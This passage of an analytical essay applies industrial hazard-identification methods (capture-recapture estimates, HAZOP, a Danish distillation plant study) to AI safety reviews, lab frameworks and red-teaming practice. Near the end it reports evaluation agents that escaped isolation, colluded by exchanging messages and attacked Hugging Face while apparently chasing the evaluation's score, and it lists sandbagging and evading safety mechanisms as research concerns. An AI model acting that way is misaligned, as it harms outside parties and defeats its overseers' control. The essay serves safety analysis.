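On this estimate, team A found 67 per cent of the hazards, team B found 50 per cent, and five hazards remain unknown. Biologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to count animals such as fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many in the next catch are marked. Software researchers borrowed the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

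The formula assumes that finding a hazard doesn't make team A any more likely than usual to be joined by team B. In practice some hazards are easy for everyone. Suppose the assistant really has 60 hazards, 20 of them easy and 40 hard:

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by team A | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by team B | 12 | 3 | 15 |
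| Found by both, on average | 9.6 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

The teams again find 20 and 15 hazards, with about ten in common, so the formula still gives a total of about 30. But this time the teams have missed 35 hazards instead of five. Their findings overlap because both teams found the easy hazards, and the formula treats that overlap as a sign that few hazards are left.

The estimate is likely to be too low when the teams have similar training and work from the same diagram. Letting them talk to each other makes this worse, because their lists will overlap more even though they haven't found more hazards. It is safest to treat an estimate from similar teams as a minimum. If they have found 25 hazards and the estimate is 30, they have probably missed some, and may have missed more than five.

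The estimate can also be too high. If team A examines the refund tool while team B examines the chat replies, their lists will overlap little even if each team finds every hazard in its own part. If the teams word two of the ten shared hazards so differently that nobody notices the matches, the counted overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 37 or 38. The formula gives no estimate if the lists don't overlap at all.

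The threat lists from the truck and self-driving companies, described earlier, show how the formula behaves in practice. It gives 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26 threats for the experts' system and 40 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 91 for the novices':

| Company | Known threats | Estimated total | Share found by each team | Share found by both teams together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, expert teams | 19 | 26 | 46% and 50% | 73% |
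| Self-driving systems, novice teams | 58 | 91 | 44% and 35% | 63% |

On this estimate, none of the four teams found more than half of the threats. The estimates are rough. One more threat in common would lower the experts' estimate from 26 to 22, and one fewer would raise it to 31. The two teams at each company also used different methods that steered them towards different threats, which would make the estimate too high. But both teams tended to find the obvious threats, which would make it too low. The lists don't show which error was larger.

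### A Danish plant, from drawings to start-up

Taylor and colleagues used several of these comparisons on one system, a plant that distilled a mixture of methanol and another product in batches under the control of a programmable computer. The plant's greatest danger was a release of methanol, which is flammable. The team consisted of the engineer in charge of the design, the plant's safety officer and two risk analysts.

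They began with a HAZOP of the drawings. They then did an action error analysis, going through the operating procedure step by step and considering what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. As a cross-check, they went through a structured list of the ways accidents happen, based on about 2,000 past cases. Two people also made a safety officer's checks. Finally, the staff tested the finished plant and started it up, a stage called commissioning.

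The analyses identified about 200 significant sources of hazard that somebody could have found from diagrams. HAZOP and action error analysis together accounted for 99 per cent of them. The list of past accidents took about 20 minutes and brought the figure to 99.5 per cent, and the safety officer's checks supplied the rest. During commissioning, the staff then found about 20 more hazards that weren't visible in the diagrams. Including these, the completeness of the desk work was:

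200 ÷ (200 + 20) ≈ 91 per cent

Taylor and colleagues round this to about 90 per cent. This assumes that all the hazards had been found by the time they wrote the report, immediately after commissioning. They said that several years of operation would be needed to judge the analysis properly. If 50 hazards were still undiscovered, the desk work had found 200 out of 270, or 74 per cent. The true figure can't be much higher than 90 per cent unless some of the hazards they counted weren't real.

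The conditions were also favourable, because the analysts used several methods on a small plant and worked in detail that they thought might not be justified in normal industrial practice. A company that ran only one HAZOP couldn't claim the same completeness.

Some of the problems at start-up show why checking drawings is not enough. Hot water from a drain pipe hit the covering of another pipe and splashed the operator. A valve was installed backwards, and several engineers examined it without noticing because it looked right. Sunlight made the computer's display unreadable. For a system like the refund assistant, the equivalent of commissioning is running the real software with test payments, because you can't tell from the table of messages that an error message appears where nobody reads it.

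### Finnish accidents and a lower figure

In Finland, Suokas observed in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* that critics increasingly objected to omissions in safety analyses, but few empirical studies had examined the problem. *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods* tested HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis and the management oversight and risk tree, which looks for weaknesses in how an organisation manages safety. The test used 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank.

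The evaluators asked which contributors to each accident the methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. Total validity was 0.55, so the methods would have identified little more than half of the contributors.

The Danish and Finnish figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The Danish figure is the share of known hazards that a real team found before start-up. The Finnish figure is a judgement about what teams would have found, and it covers accidents in working plants. If earlier precautions had dealt with the easiest hazards at those plants, the hazards behind the remaining accidents would be hard to find with any method.

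On the other hand, the evaluators knew how each accident had happened. Once you know that a pipe blocked, it is easier to see that the guide word "no flow" could have led a team to think of the blockage. A team without that knowledge might apply the same guide word and think of something else. So 0.55 is a better estimate of what a team could find with these methods than of what an ordinary team would find.

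### Comparing one method with another

The Danish study also suggests why one method finds problems that another misses. Taylor and colleagues list eight examples of problems that came up in the action error analysis after the HAZOP. One valve could stay open from an earlier step, and a temperature sensor was placed where it would give poor readings when the plant changed state. What is normal in a batch plant changes from hour to hour, but the operating procedures hadn't been available for the HAZOP, so the team had no list of the steps at which a valve ought to close.

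The comparison favors action error analysis, which came second, when the team knew the plant better and had more documents. It also used 45 person-hours of meetings, while the HAZOP used 15 person-hours of meetings and ten of desk work. A second HAZOP that included the procedures might have found many of the same problems. Still, the result supports giving a team different kinds of description, such as a diagram of the refund assistant's messages and an account of the supervisor's working day.

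Printing common causes on the form may also have helped the analysts find more hazards. In an earlier HAZOP of a different design, they had used blank tables with a list of deviations. For the distillation unit, they added a list of common causes. On similar equipment in the two designs, they recorded nine disturbances and problems with the old form and 19 with the new one. Taylor and colleagues found the list of causes especially helpful towards the end of a long analysis, when people were running out of imagination and patience. But the team's practice on the earlier design could account for part of the improvement.

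Comparisons of computer-aided methods have similar weaknesses. Researchers applied D-higraphs and multilevel flow modelling, two ways of modelling a plant's functions, to the same distillation plant, and Pasman and Rogers report that the results were no different. Wu and Lind (2017) object in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* that the study didn't really compare the two on the same scenarios. Lind invented multilevel flow modelling, so he isn't neutral, but the objection is fair because two programs can produce equally long lists of hazards with little in common.

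Pasman and Rogers also note that nobody had organised a round-robin, in which every group analyses the same plant and the organisers compare the results. Without one, most claims that a method is more complete come from the people who developed it and applied it to a plant they chose.

### What practitioners blame for omissions

Experienced review leaders' explanations for missed hazards are weaker evidence than a comparison of lists, but they can suggest what to measure.

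Wu and Lind reproduce a list of 17 possible sources of error and omission in a HAZOP, many with examples from investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. Four are constraints on the study, such as a narrow scope or too little time. Six are errors, such as relying on an outdated drawing or on a safeguard that nobody maintains. The other seven are omissions in the analysis, such as leaving out a guide word or ignoring start-up and shutdown. At BP's Texas City refinery, for example, the analysis didn't consider start-up and shutdown, and high-level alarms didn't work. In another case, which involved a release of oleum, a form of concentrated sulphuric acid, the drawing left out an emergency power supply.

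The list doesn't include discussing fixes. That could contribute to "not enough time or budget", but that entry is among those with no accident as an example. Investigators may have had little chance to find one, because although an accident report can establish that a hazard is missing from a worksheet, the worksheet seldom records what people were discussing when they should have found it.

Feltoe lists problem solving as a common way for a HAZOP to fail, but the only consequence he gives for it is lost time. He lists unidentified hazards as a consequence of a different failure, in which a design engineer defends the design against every question. He would presumably agree that a team that runs out of time misses hazards, but his list gives no reason to think that discussing fixes does more damage than defensiveness.

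Other explanations concern attention. Rushton and colleagues point out that a HAZOP gives a team several chances to find the same scenario, because a disturbance in one pipe can appear again as a cause in the next. This repetition is useful but tedious, and people may lose interest in suggesting causes. Kjærsgaard and Hansen, two of the Danish plant's staff, noticed that people who know the technique work faster, but the familiar questions become tiring and the analysis may become superficial. They recommended meetings of no more than two or three hours.

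A review that speeds up could therefore be a good or a bad sign. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) reports a survey of British engineering contractors confirming the common belief that these studies usually get faster. Taylor and colleagues explain that later parts of a plant often repeat problems the team has already solved. But a tired team would also get through the worksheet more quickly. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to check whether the later parts had fewer new hazards, perhaps by asking a fresh team to review them first.

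### How many hazards go missing because of fixes

None of these studies measures what share of missed hazards is due to discussing fixes. The Danish report comes closest, because it describes how the team missed individual hazards.

One concerned the condenser, where hot vapour cools and turns to liquid. The team knew that the product could freeze there but didn't think it serious, and it caused more trouble after start-up than they had expected. Taylor and colleagues think that one problem with the condenser was "masked" because solving a different blockage, caused by a lack of heating on a pipe, drew the team's attention away from the condenser. This is an example of the effect that supporters of the find-first rule worry about, though the explanation is uncertain. The report also blames the form, which tended to hide problems with heat exchangers.

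The other case was more dangerous. Shortly before the plant started up, the team discovered that a single fault in the computer's output could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had already found the general problem, changed the interlocks on the emptying valves, and fitted self-closing nozzles to most of the receiving tanks. Some people were unsure about adding a second valve below the main vessel because residue might freeze in it. The written action was ambiguous and the changes so far had reduced the problem, so nobody finished solving it.

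Here the team found a hazard, fixed part of it, and stopped treating the rest as urgent. Taylor and colleagues drew the lesson "After finding a solution to a safety problem, reanalyse the solution". Keeping the hazard open until somebody had checked the fix would probably have helped. Postponing the discussion of fixes might not have helped, since a separate meeting can also produce an ambiguous action.

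Fixes played a part in two of the 20 entries on the commissioning list, but that proportion means very little, because several entries were ordinary startup problems and any hazard that was still masked wouldn't be on the list. The team also followed a moderate version of the find-first rule. It discussed each problem for a few minutes, then gave it to a named person if it was too difficult or if information was missing. We can't tell from the report what this rule prevented, because there was no similar team with no such rule, or a stricter one, to compare against.

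The report does support the argument about time. The first HAZOP covered 34 sections of plant in about 15 hours, or about 26 minutes a section, and led to 14 changes. The second covered seven sections in about five hours, or about 43 minutes a section, and led to 12. Taylor and colleagues suggest that most of the time in an analysis goes on the problems that arise and the changes people make, rather than the analysis itself. But the second HAZOP was more thorough, so some of the extra time went on finding more hazards.

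### Records that would let someone check

Many reviews don't record enough for anyone to make these comparisons. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore companies and found three levels of recording. Some companies recorded only the items that led to an action, some also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with, and some made an entry for every guide word, even when the team found nothing. Only the fullest record shows which deviations the team considered. Rushton and colleagues say that incomplete records seriously undermine attempts to check the quality of a HAZOP, but that a fuller record doesn't necessarily mean a better study.

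Timestamps would help too. Turner proposes that the secretary record a start time for every line of the worksheet and code each line as, for example, a new hazard, a partial copy of an earlier entry, or a break. He found no earlier research that had timed reviews line by line. For one of his case studies, an eight-day HAZOP of 71 drawings, he had only the times of the lunch breaks and the start and end of each day, so he couldn't tell whether the team had sped up.

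He gives an example of the format with eight lines about new hazards. The two lines that led to recommendations averaged 11.4 minutes, and the other six averaged 6.5. Eight lines are too few to prove anything, and a hazard that needs action may simply take longer to understand. But with several hundred such lines, a researcher could start to see how much time recommendations take.

Turner also gives each line a value, but it is a poor measure of completeness because it counts recommendations as well as hazards. A new hazard is worth 1 and each recommendation adds 1.5, so a team that found one hazard and proposed two fixes would score 4, the same as a team that found four hazards and proposed none. The number of new hazards per hour is the better measure.

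If the secretary also noted what led to each hazard, the shop could make the comparison suggested earlier, between discussions of fixes and the ordinary search, without anyone having to code a recording. Part of the record might look like this:

| Start | Topic | New hazard | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Refund request, "more" | The model refunds the whole order when one item came back | Guide word |
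| 10:06 | Proposed £50 limit | A customer collects several £40 refunds | Discussion of a fix |
| 10:11 | Refund request, "less" | The model leaves out a delivery charge | Guide word |
| 10:14 | Wording of the refund message | None | Discussion of a fix |

The shop still wouldn't know which hazards the team would have found anyway. If people write their own lists before the meeting, the shop should keep those lists unchanged, because the overlap between them would also give a capture-recapture estimate of how many hazards were missed, with almost no extra work.

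The team should also write down the boundaries of its review. Taylor and colleagues found that hazards at the edge of the plant were especially easy to omit, and recommend asking which hazards a boundary leaves out and why. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. In the shop's case, the team should record that it didn't examine advice about product safety, so that nobody later assumes the assistant handles such questions well because the review doesn't list the heater problem.

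When something goes wrong, the shop can compare it with the record. If a customer receives two refunds in March, the hazard may be missing from the list, or the team may have listed it and then judged it minor, fixed only part of it, or placed it outside the scope. Each of these calls for a different remedy. The boiling methanol would count as partly fixed and the frozen condenser as judged minor. A company that recorded both as "missed" might buy a longer checklist, even though both hazards were already on the list.

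## What AI safety reviews include and leave out

A team can find most of the hazards within its scope and still miss a serious one that the scope excluded. The largest AI developers publish documents describing which risks and models their safety reviews cover and what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Readers learn much less from these documents about how a developer searched for hazards before deciding what to cover.

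### A few dangers, each with a threshold

In most of these documents, the company names a few dangerous abilities in advance, sets a threshold for each, and decides which safeguards it will need if a model crosses one. Staff then test new models against the thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

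The online shop could do the same for its refund assistant. It might name one danger, "the model refunds more than the shop owes", and set the threshold at three excessive refunds in 1,000 test conversations. If a new version of the model exceeds that threshold, a supervisor must approve every refund. The shop can easily repeat the test and compare results from month to month. But the test measures only excessive refunds, so it may never show the shop that customers also ask whether a heater that smells of burning is safe to use.

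Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types. The third applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that later leads to disaster. The fourth applies to systems that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. For known weapons, the planned safeguards include conversation filters, restrictions on who may use the model without those filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

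The people who write such a framework do much of the hazard finding before testers have a model to test, and they attach a fix to each hazard as they list it. The testers then determine how close the model has come to a hazard the writers have already described, which is more like scoring in FMEA than working through guide words.

### How a danger gets onto the list

OpenAI lists a danger only if it meets five published criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), three areas qualified as "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

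The second criterion, measurability, is the most worrying because a severe danger that nobody knows how to measure can't become a Tracked Category. The requirement makes sense for a framework built on thresholds, since OpenAI needs a measurement before it can set one.

OpenAI keeps a second list, the "Research Categories", for dangers it doesn't yet understand well or can't yet evaluate properly. The Decoder's examples are a model copying itself without human help, a model deliberately doing badly in tests (sandbagging), and a model getting around safety mechanisms. The list keeps these dangers on record while researchers work on threat models and tests for them, as the shop's team kept the late refund on its worksheet without a suggestion beside it.

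Developers also disagree about how severe a danger has to be to be covered. Anthropic's policy covers harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also covers a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that shut down several hospitals could easily fall under OpenAI's framework but not Anthropic's policy.

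Because of this difference, OpenAI's most urgent listed danger in August 2026, critical cyber capabilities, was outside Anthropic's core threat models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's latest risk report, names three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it odd to leave out cyber risks, though he understood the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. A week before Anthropic's report came out, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models.

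Listing a hazard also doesn't guarantee that reviewers search for it thoroughly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats alongside chemical and biological ones, but concentrates its safeguards on chemical and biological threats and says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Both companies disclose these limits and give reasons for them, but someone who read only the category names would overestimate what the reviewers had examined.

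### Looking for dangers that aren't on the list

Anthropic says its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it deals with other risks through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it must explain how it chose the threats it assessed and cover at least those in the policy. The February 2026 *Risk Report* concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Staff who comment on a draft look for gaps in the analysis, which gives them a chance to object that a threat is missing.

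The policy also includes a plan to log all critical AI development work inside the company and have AI search the logs for security threats, concerning behaviour and other problems. The search could find a problem nobody had listed, but it can only cover what has already happened, and whoever sets it up still has to decide what counts as concerning.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's Research Categories as a way of keeping up with emerging capabilities. OpenAI also collects reports of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and reassesses its governance framework at least once every 12 months. A year is a long time in this field, where Anthropic changed its own policy five times in the first seven months of 2026.

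The best evidence on Google DeepMind is Mylius's September 2025 review of its 2025 framework and those of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The developers mentioned workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but he found no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards. Google DeepMind may have added one since, and any of these companies may use a method without publishing it.

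The current documents from Anthropic and OpenAI give more detail about who advises the company and how often it revisits its list. Neither company's documents describe a procedure that another team could repeat, as it could with guide words or the four types of unsafe control action. OpenAI's Research Categories are the clearest provision for a danger that isn't ready for a threshold, but they only help once someone has noticed the danger.

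Outside reviewers can help find gaps in a safety report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence. But it thought the argument about this risk overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely, which could also contribute to the threat.

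Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. It may ask for reviews at other times, as it did with METR, and the trust that helps oversee the company can request one. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on the quality of the information and reasoning, any disagreements with key claims, and ways to reduce risk. It could easily add a question about which threats it should have assessed but didn't.

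### What the EU Code asks for

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess their most capable models for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to list other risks that a model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to decide which are serious enough to assess in full.

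The Code also directs their attention to different sources of risk. In Ziosi and colleagues' summary, these include a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do), and other sources such as its configuration and context. In the refund assistant, the ability to work out a refund is a capability, and a habit of skipping the order lookup is a propensity. The refund tool, which pays without anyone's approval, is an affordance. Without that tool, the model could no longer lose the shop £40, even if it still skipped the lookup.

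In May, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework as its public response to the Code. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI identifies risks through what it calls a holistic process, which draws on its own research, academics, independent experts, an industry body and governments. The process produces the same four risk categories that the Code names.

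The Code's fixed list seems to have widened OpenAI's own. Harmful manipulation wasn't among the three Tracked Categories of 2025, and OpenAI now has to address it. But the company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and hasn't set risk tiers for it as it did for the three Tracked Categories. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before. That could be right for an influence campaign, which depends on who runs it and how many accounts they use, but people may be exposed to the hazard before reviewers find it.

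The open half of OpenAI's answer is harder to judge. The framework lists the four categories that came out of the process but not the risks OpenAI considered and rejected. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the company searched widely and found only these four serious enough, or started from the Code's four.

Anthropic, which also signed the Code, promises to use documents separate from its voluntary policy to address legal requirements that the policy doesn't cover. This keeps the policy short, but anyone who wants to know everything Anthropic reviews has to read several documents and work out what none of them covers.

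Signatories must also model how the risks could lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues reviewed the scenarios that developers and researchers had made public by 2025. They found that most concentrated on one field, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually didn't trace every step from hazard to harm. Such scenarios can be very useful to people working on that field, but a company can't use them to find out which fields it has overlooked.

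### Five unsolved problems

Ziosi and colleagues' review, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in February 2026, lists five open problems in identifying the risks of the most advanced AI:

1. How can developers systematically consider affordances, deployment settings and the way people use AI, as well as what a model can do and tends to do?
2. How can they find risks that come from complex interactions, or that nobody knows about yet?
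3. How can they identify possible events that have never happened before?
4. How should they judge whether a safeguard works when few people have used it for long?
5. How can they foresee consequences that appear only after other companies build products on a model?

The review attributes the first problem to poor implementation, since the EU Code and other guidance already tell developers to look beyond the model, but many companies' frameworks still concentrate on capabilities and propensities. This problem should be the easiest of the five to improve, because a team can list a model's tools, accounts and connections without new science.

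Ziosi and colleagues blame the second, third and fifth problems on a poor fit between advanced AI and established risk management. They mention one technique that can help, the fishbone diagram, in which a team starts from a bad outcome and works back through its possible causes. It suits cases where the team knows little about the hazard but can say what outcome it fears. It's a poor way to study competition between companies, where each company's decision changes what the others do next.

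The fourth problem is that an AI review team that follows the HAZOP format and writes existing safeguards beside each deviation may trust those safeguards too much. A chemical engineer can usually look up how often a relief valve sticks, but nobody has comparable records for a conversation filter that an AI company introduced last spring.

### A fixed list or an open search

With a fixed list, biologists can spend months designing a good test for one kind of weapon, and the company can use that test on each new model. The list also lets a company decide in advance how to respond, when no product launch depends on the decision. In August OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on experts' assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. A team that first had to agree on whether cyber capabilities mattered would have taken longer.

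Companies use different lists of threats, so a reader can't compare Anthropic's results with OpenAI's to see which has the safer model. Each company's thresholds can also change. Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025 and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz objects that the new wording on biological weapons covers only models that replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model might help. Testers who follow the new definition could miss those other ways.

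A fixed list of hazards determines which questions testers ask, but they still need judgement to answer them and can disagree about the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed a threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

An open search can find the heater question, but it has no clear stopping point, so a manager with a release date has reason to prefer tests with a defined end. The searchers may also spend a week on something trivial, and two searches of the same model may produce lists that are hard to compare.

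A review can divide its time between testing for listed dangers and looking for unlisted ones. Suppose a company has 20 days of testers' time and four listed dangers. It could give each danger five days, or give each four days and leave four for people who may look at anything except the listed dangers. The second plan cuts the time for each listed danger by a fifth. If two people search separately during the remaining four days, the company can use the overlap between their lists to make a capture-recapture estimate of how many dangers both missed.

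How much time to set aside for the open search is a matter of judgement. If the search keeps turning up serious hazards, the company should give it more time and add those hazards to the list. If it finds nothing for three models in a row, the list may be very good, or the searchers may be missing the same hazards as the people who wrote the list because they all had the same training. The company could check by adding a searcher with a different background, such as a customer-service worker or a nurse.

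### Where the system ends

Reviewers also decide how much of the world around a model to examine. For the refund assistant, a wider boundary brings in different hazards:

| Boundary | A hazard that it brings in |
|---|---|
| The language model | The model invents a refund policy |
| The product | The refund tool pays twice when a confirmation goes missing |
| The organisation | Nobody has the authority to switch the refund tool off at weekends |
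| The test environment as well | A test uses the real payment provider by mistake and pays out real money |

A review of the model alone is the easiest to repeat, and a developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses can't examine all their products. But the narrower the review, the more the reviewers have to assume about what they left out. Testers who examine only the model assume that the tools it uses, such as one that issues refunds, work, and reviewers who examine only the product still assume that someone is monitoring it.

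Ziosi and colleagues add that the boundary is hard to find. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third connect it to its own software, and no standard method exists for listing who depends on whom. They expect blind spots where the parts join. Taylor and colleagues found similar blind spots at the edges of the Danish distillation plant.

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a whole AI company as the system. They found that developers' published documents describe access controls, monitoring and code review in detail, but contain much less about who writes the rules these controls enforce. The documents also authorize one named role to temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but don't identify anyone with the power to reduce it.

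Developers mostly decide what their safety reviews cover by whether a model is deployed, meaning that people have started to use it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly released models, as well as any model used only inside the company that could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceeding those in earlier reports. OpenAI's governance framework covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around human oversight. A model being tested may not be released or in use inside the company, though OpenAI says it may also assess risks during development.

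Mylius drew a similar line in his STPA of an AI research assistant. He put the internet outside the system and left out testing before deployment. Both choices were reasonable for a demonstration by one person, but together they would exclude an accident in which a model being tested harms somebody on the internet, as happened at OpenAI the following summer.

### An evaluation that harmed another company

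In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to METR to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

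The evaluation was measuring a danger that OpenAI had listed for years. If the reviewers had looked only at the model, a successful attack would have been just a high score. The harm came from the other agents, the scoring system, and a connection between the test and someone else's computers, all of which were outside the model.

OpenAI's governance framework, published about six weeks before the attack, gives some idea of what the company was relying on. Among its measures against insider threats, OpenAI lists running models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, "with restricted egress by default", meaning that little can get out. The framework describes general practice, not how OpenAI had set up this particular evaluation. It also presents the sandbox as a safeguard without discussing what could happen if one failed, which is the question Feltoe would have a HAZOP team ask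 first.

Afterwards, OpenAI extended its attention to earlier stages of its work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said the incident and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process", which covers much more than released models.

### Filters that contractors didn't have

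Anthropic disclosed a different kind of gap that August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's Risk Report, that contractors' exchanges with its models went without bioweapon filters for eleven months, at roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. That figure measures how much use went unfiltered, but it doesn't show whether any contractor wanted to build a weapon.

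A longer list of dangers wouldn't have helped, because biological weapons were already at the top of Anthropic's list and filters were its main planned safeguard. It matters more which people and which routes to the model the reviewers considered. In the policy that took effect in July, the recommendations on chemical and biological weapons concern people who use a developer's products or steal a model. Contractors who work for the company don't fit either group very well. Anthropic mentions "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" only in its recommendations for the automated-research threshold, which is more advanced.

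Another, simpler explanation is that the reviewers meant the filters to cover contractors, but somebody may have failed to switch them on. In that case, the scope was fine and the company needed a better way to check its safeguards. The 133 million unfiltered exchanges are consistent with both explanations, which call for different fixes.

### What an incident can't tell us

These cases show only that the hazards were not under control. Somebody may have listed them beforehand, so the cases don't prove that the reviewers lacked imagination. Hindsight also makes the route to the harm look more obvious than it was, as with the Finnish accidents.

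Documents written before an incident are a better guide to what people foresaw than anyone's memory. OpenAI's 2025 list included cybersecurity among the dangers it tracked and getting around safety mechanisms among those it was researching. Its May 2026 framework counted a model evading its developer's controls as loss of control. So people at OpenAI had written down the main elements of the July attack. The published lists don't show whether anyone had asked what would happen if they all occurred together during a test.

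Review teams could write a dated note about possible hazards before each evaluation. For example, before a shop tests a new version of its AI assistant, the team could record which real systems the test can reach, what would happen if each barrier failed, who outside the shop could lose money, and who can stop the test overnight.

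## How AI red-team sessions are run and how findings become fixes

The organisers of a red-team exercise decide which harms to look for, who will look, and which version of the system the testers will get. Afterwards, somebody has to turn the transcripts into changes to the system. Developers often repeat both steps several times before a release, so the fixes they choose can also affect what the testers look for next.

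### Choosing the harms and the testers

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's practice as of November 2024. Staff first decide which areas matter most for a model, then recruit testers suited to those areas. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL-E 3 they worried more about misleading and biased images. Ideally, they write a few starting questions for each area about what could go wrong, who might get hurt, and who or what would cause it. Staff usually make the first choice of areas because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then refine or add to the list.

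Microsoft's internal red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on that work and recommends starting with the harm that could occur in real use, then working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. The same model might help people write stories in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where mistakes are much more dangerous. STPA analysts start from losses for a similar reason. A team testing the refund assistant would begin with "the shop pays the wrong person" instead of a list of well-known tricks for fooling language models.

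The organisers also choose which users the testers will imitate. Microsoft's testers play both attackers and ordinary people who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the accidental case is probably worse, even if the model produces the same words. They say most AI safety research nevertheless assumes an attacker. In one operation, the testers posed to a chatbot as people who had lost a relative or were thinking of harming themselves. An exercise with only attackers would probably not include the refund assistant's customer whose heater smells of burning, because she isn't trying to trick anyone.

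### Access, instructions and time

Testers can be given a model with or without its safeguards. According to Ahmad and colleagues, an early version without safeguards helps a developer learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and gives testers more freedom to find new risks. But early versions can be awkward to use, and the findings may be out of date by release. A version with safeguards shows which harms still get through. Only the released product has every protection, including account monitoring, and by then the public is using it too.

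An organiser who can test both ways could start with the safeguards off and then switch them on. Feltoe recommends the same order to HAZOP teams considering existing safeguards.

Instructions vary as well. OpenAI gives testers a lot of freedom when it wants to discover new risks, but for more structured tests it sets the topics, the imagined attackers and the format of the findings. The interface also affects how people test. An ordinary chat window encourages them to behave like customers, while a form for labelling answers leads them through set tasks.

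Feffer and colleagues found drawbacks to both specific and vague instructions in their 2024 study of six exercises. Specific instructions can bias testers towards the problems the organisers already had in mind, but vague ones can produce findings with little bearing on real use. Even when free to choose what to test, some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowd workers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two developers reported six or seven months of testing before a release. An organiser with only an hour could tell testers to move on after three similar successes.

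### Recording and rating what testers find

OpenAI asks its testers to record each prompt and response, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasoning behind the rating. The reasoning is useful because a "high" rating could mean that the answer was shocking, that it would help a criminal, or that the tester got it on the first attempt.

Some findings are hard to rate because people disagree about what counts as harm. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by the risks they examined. Of these, 69 papers covered only risks that people may define or judge differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 covered only risks that Feffer and colleagues treat as unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information.

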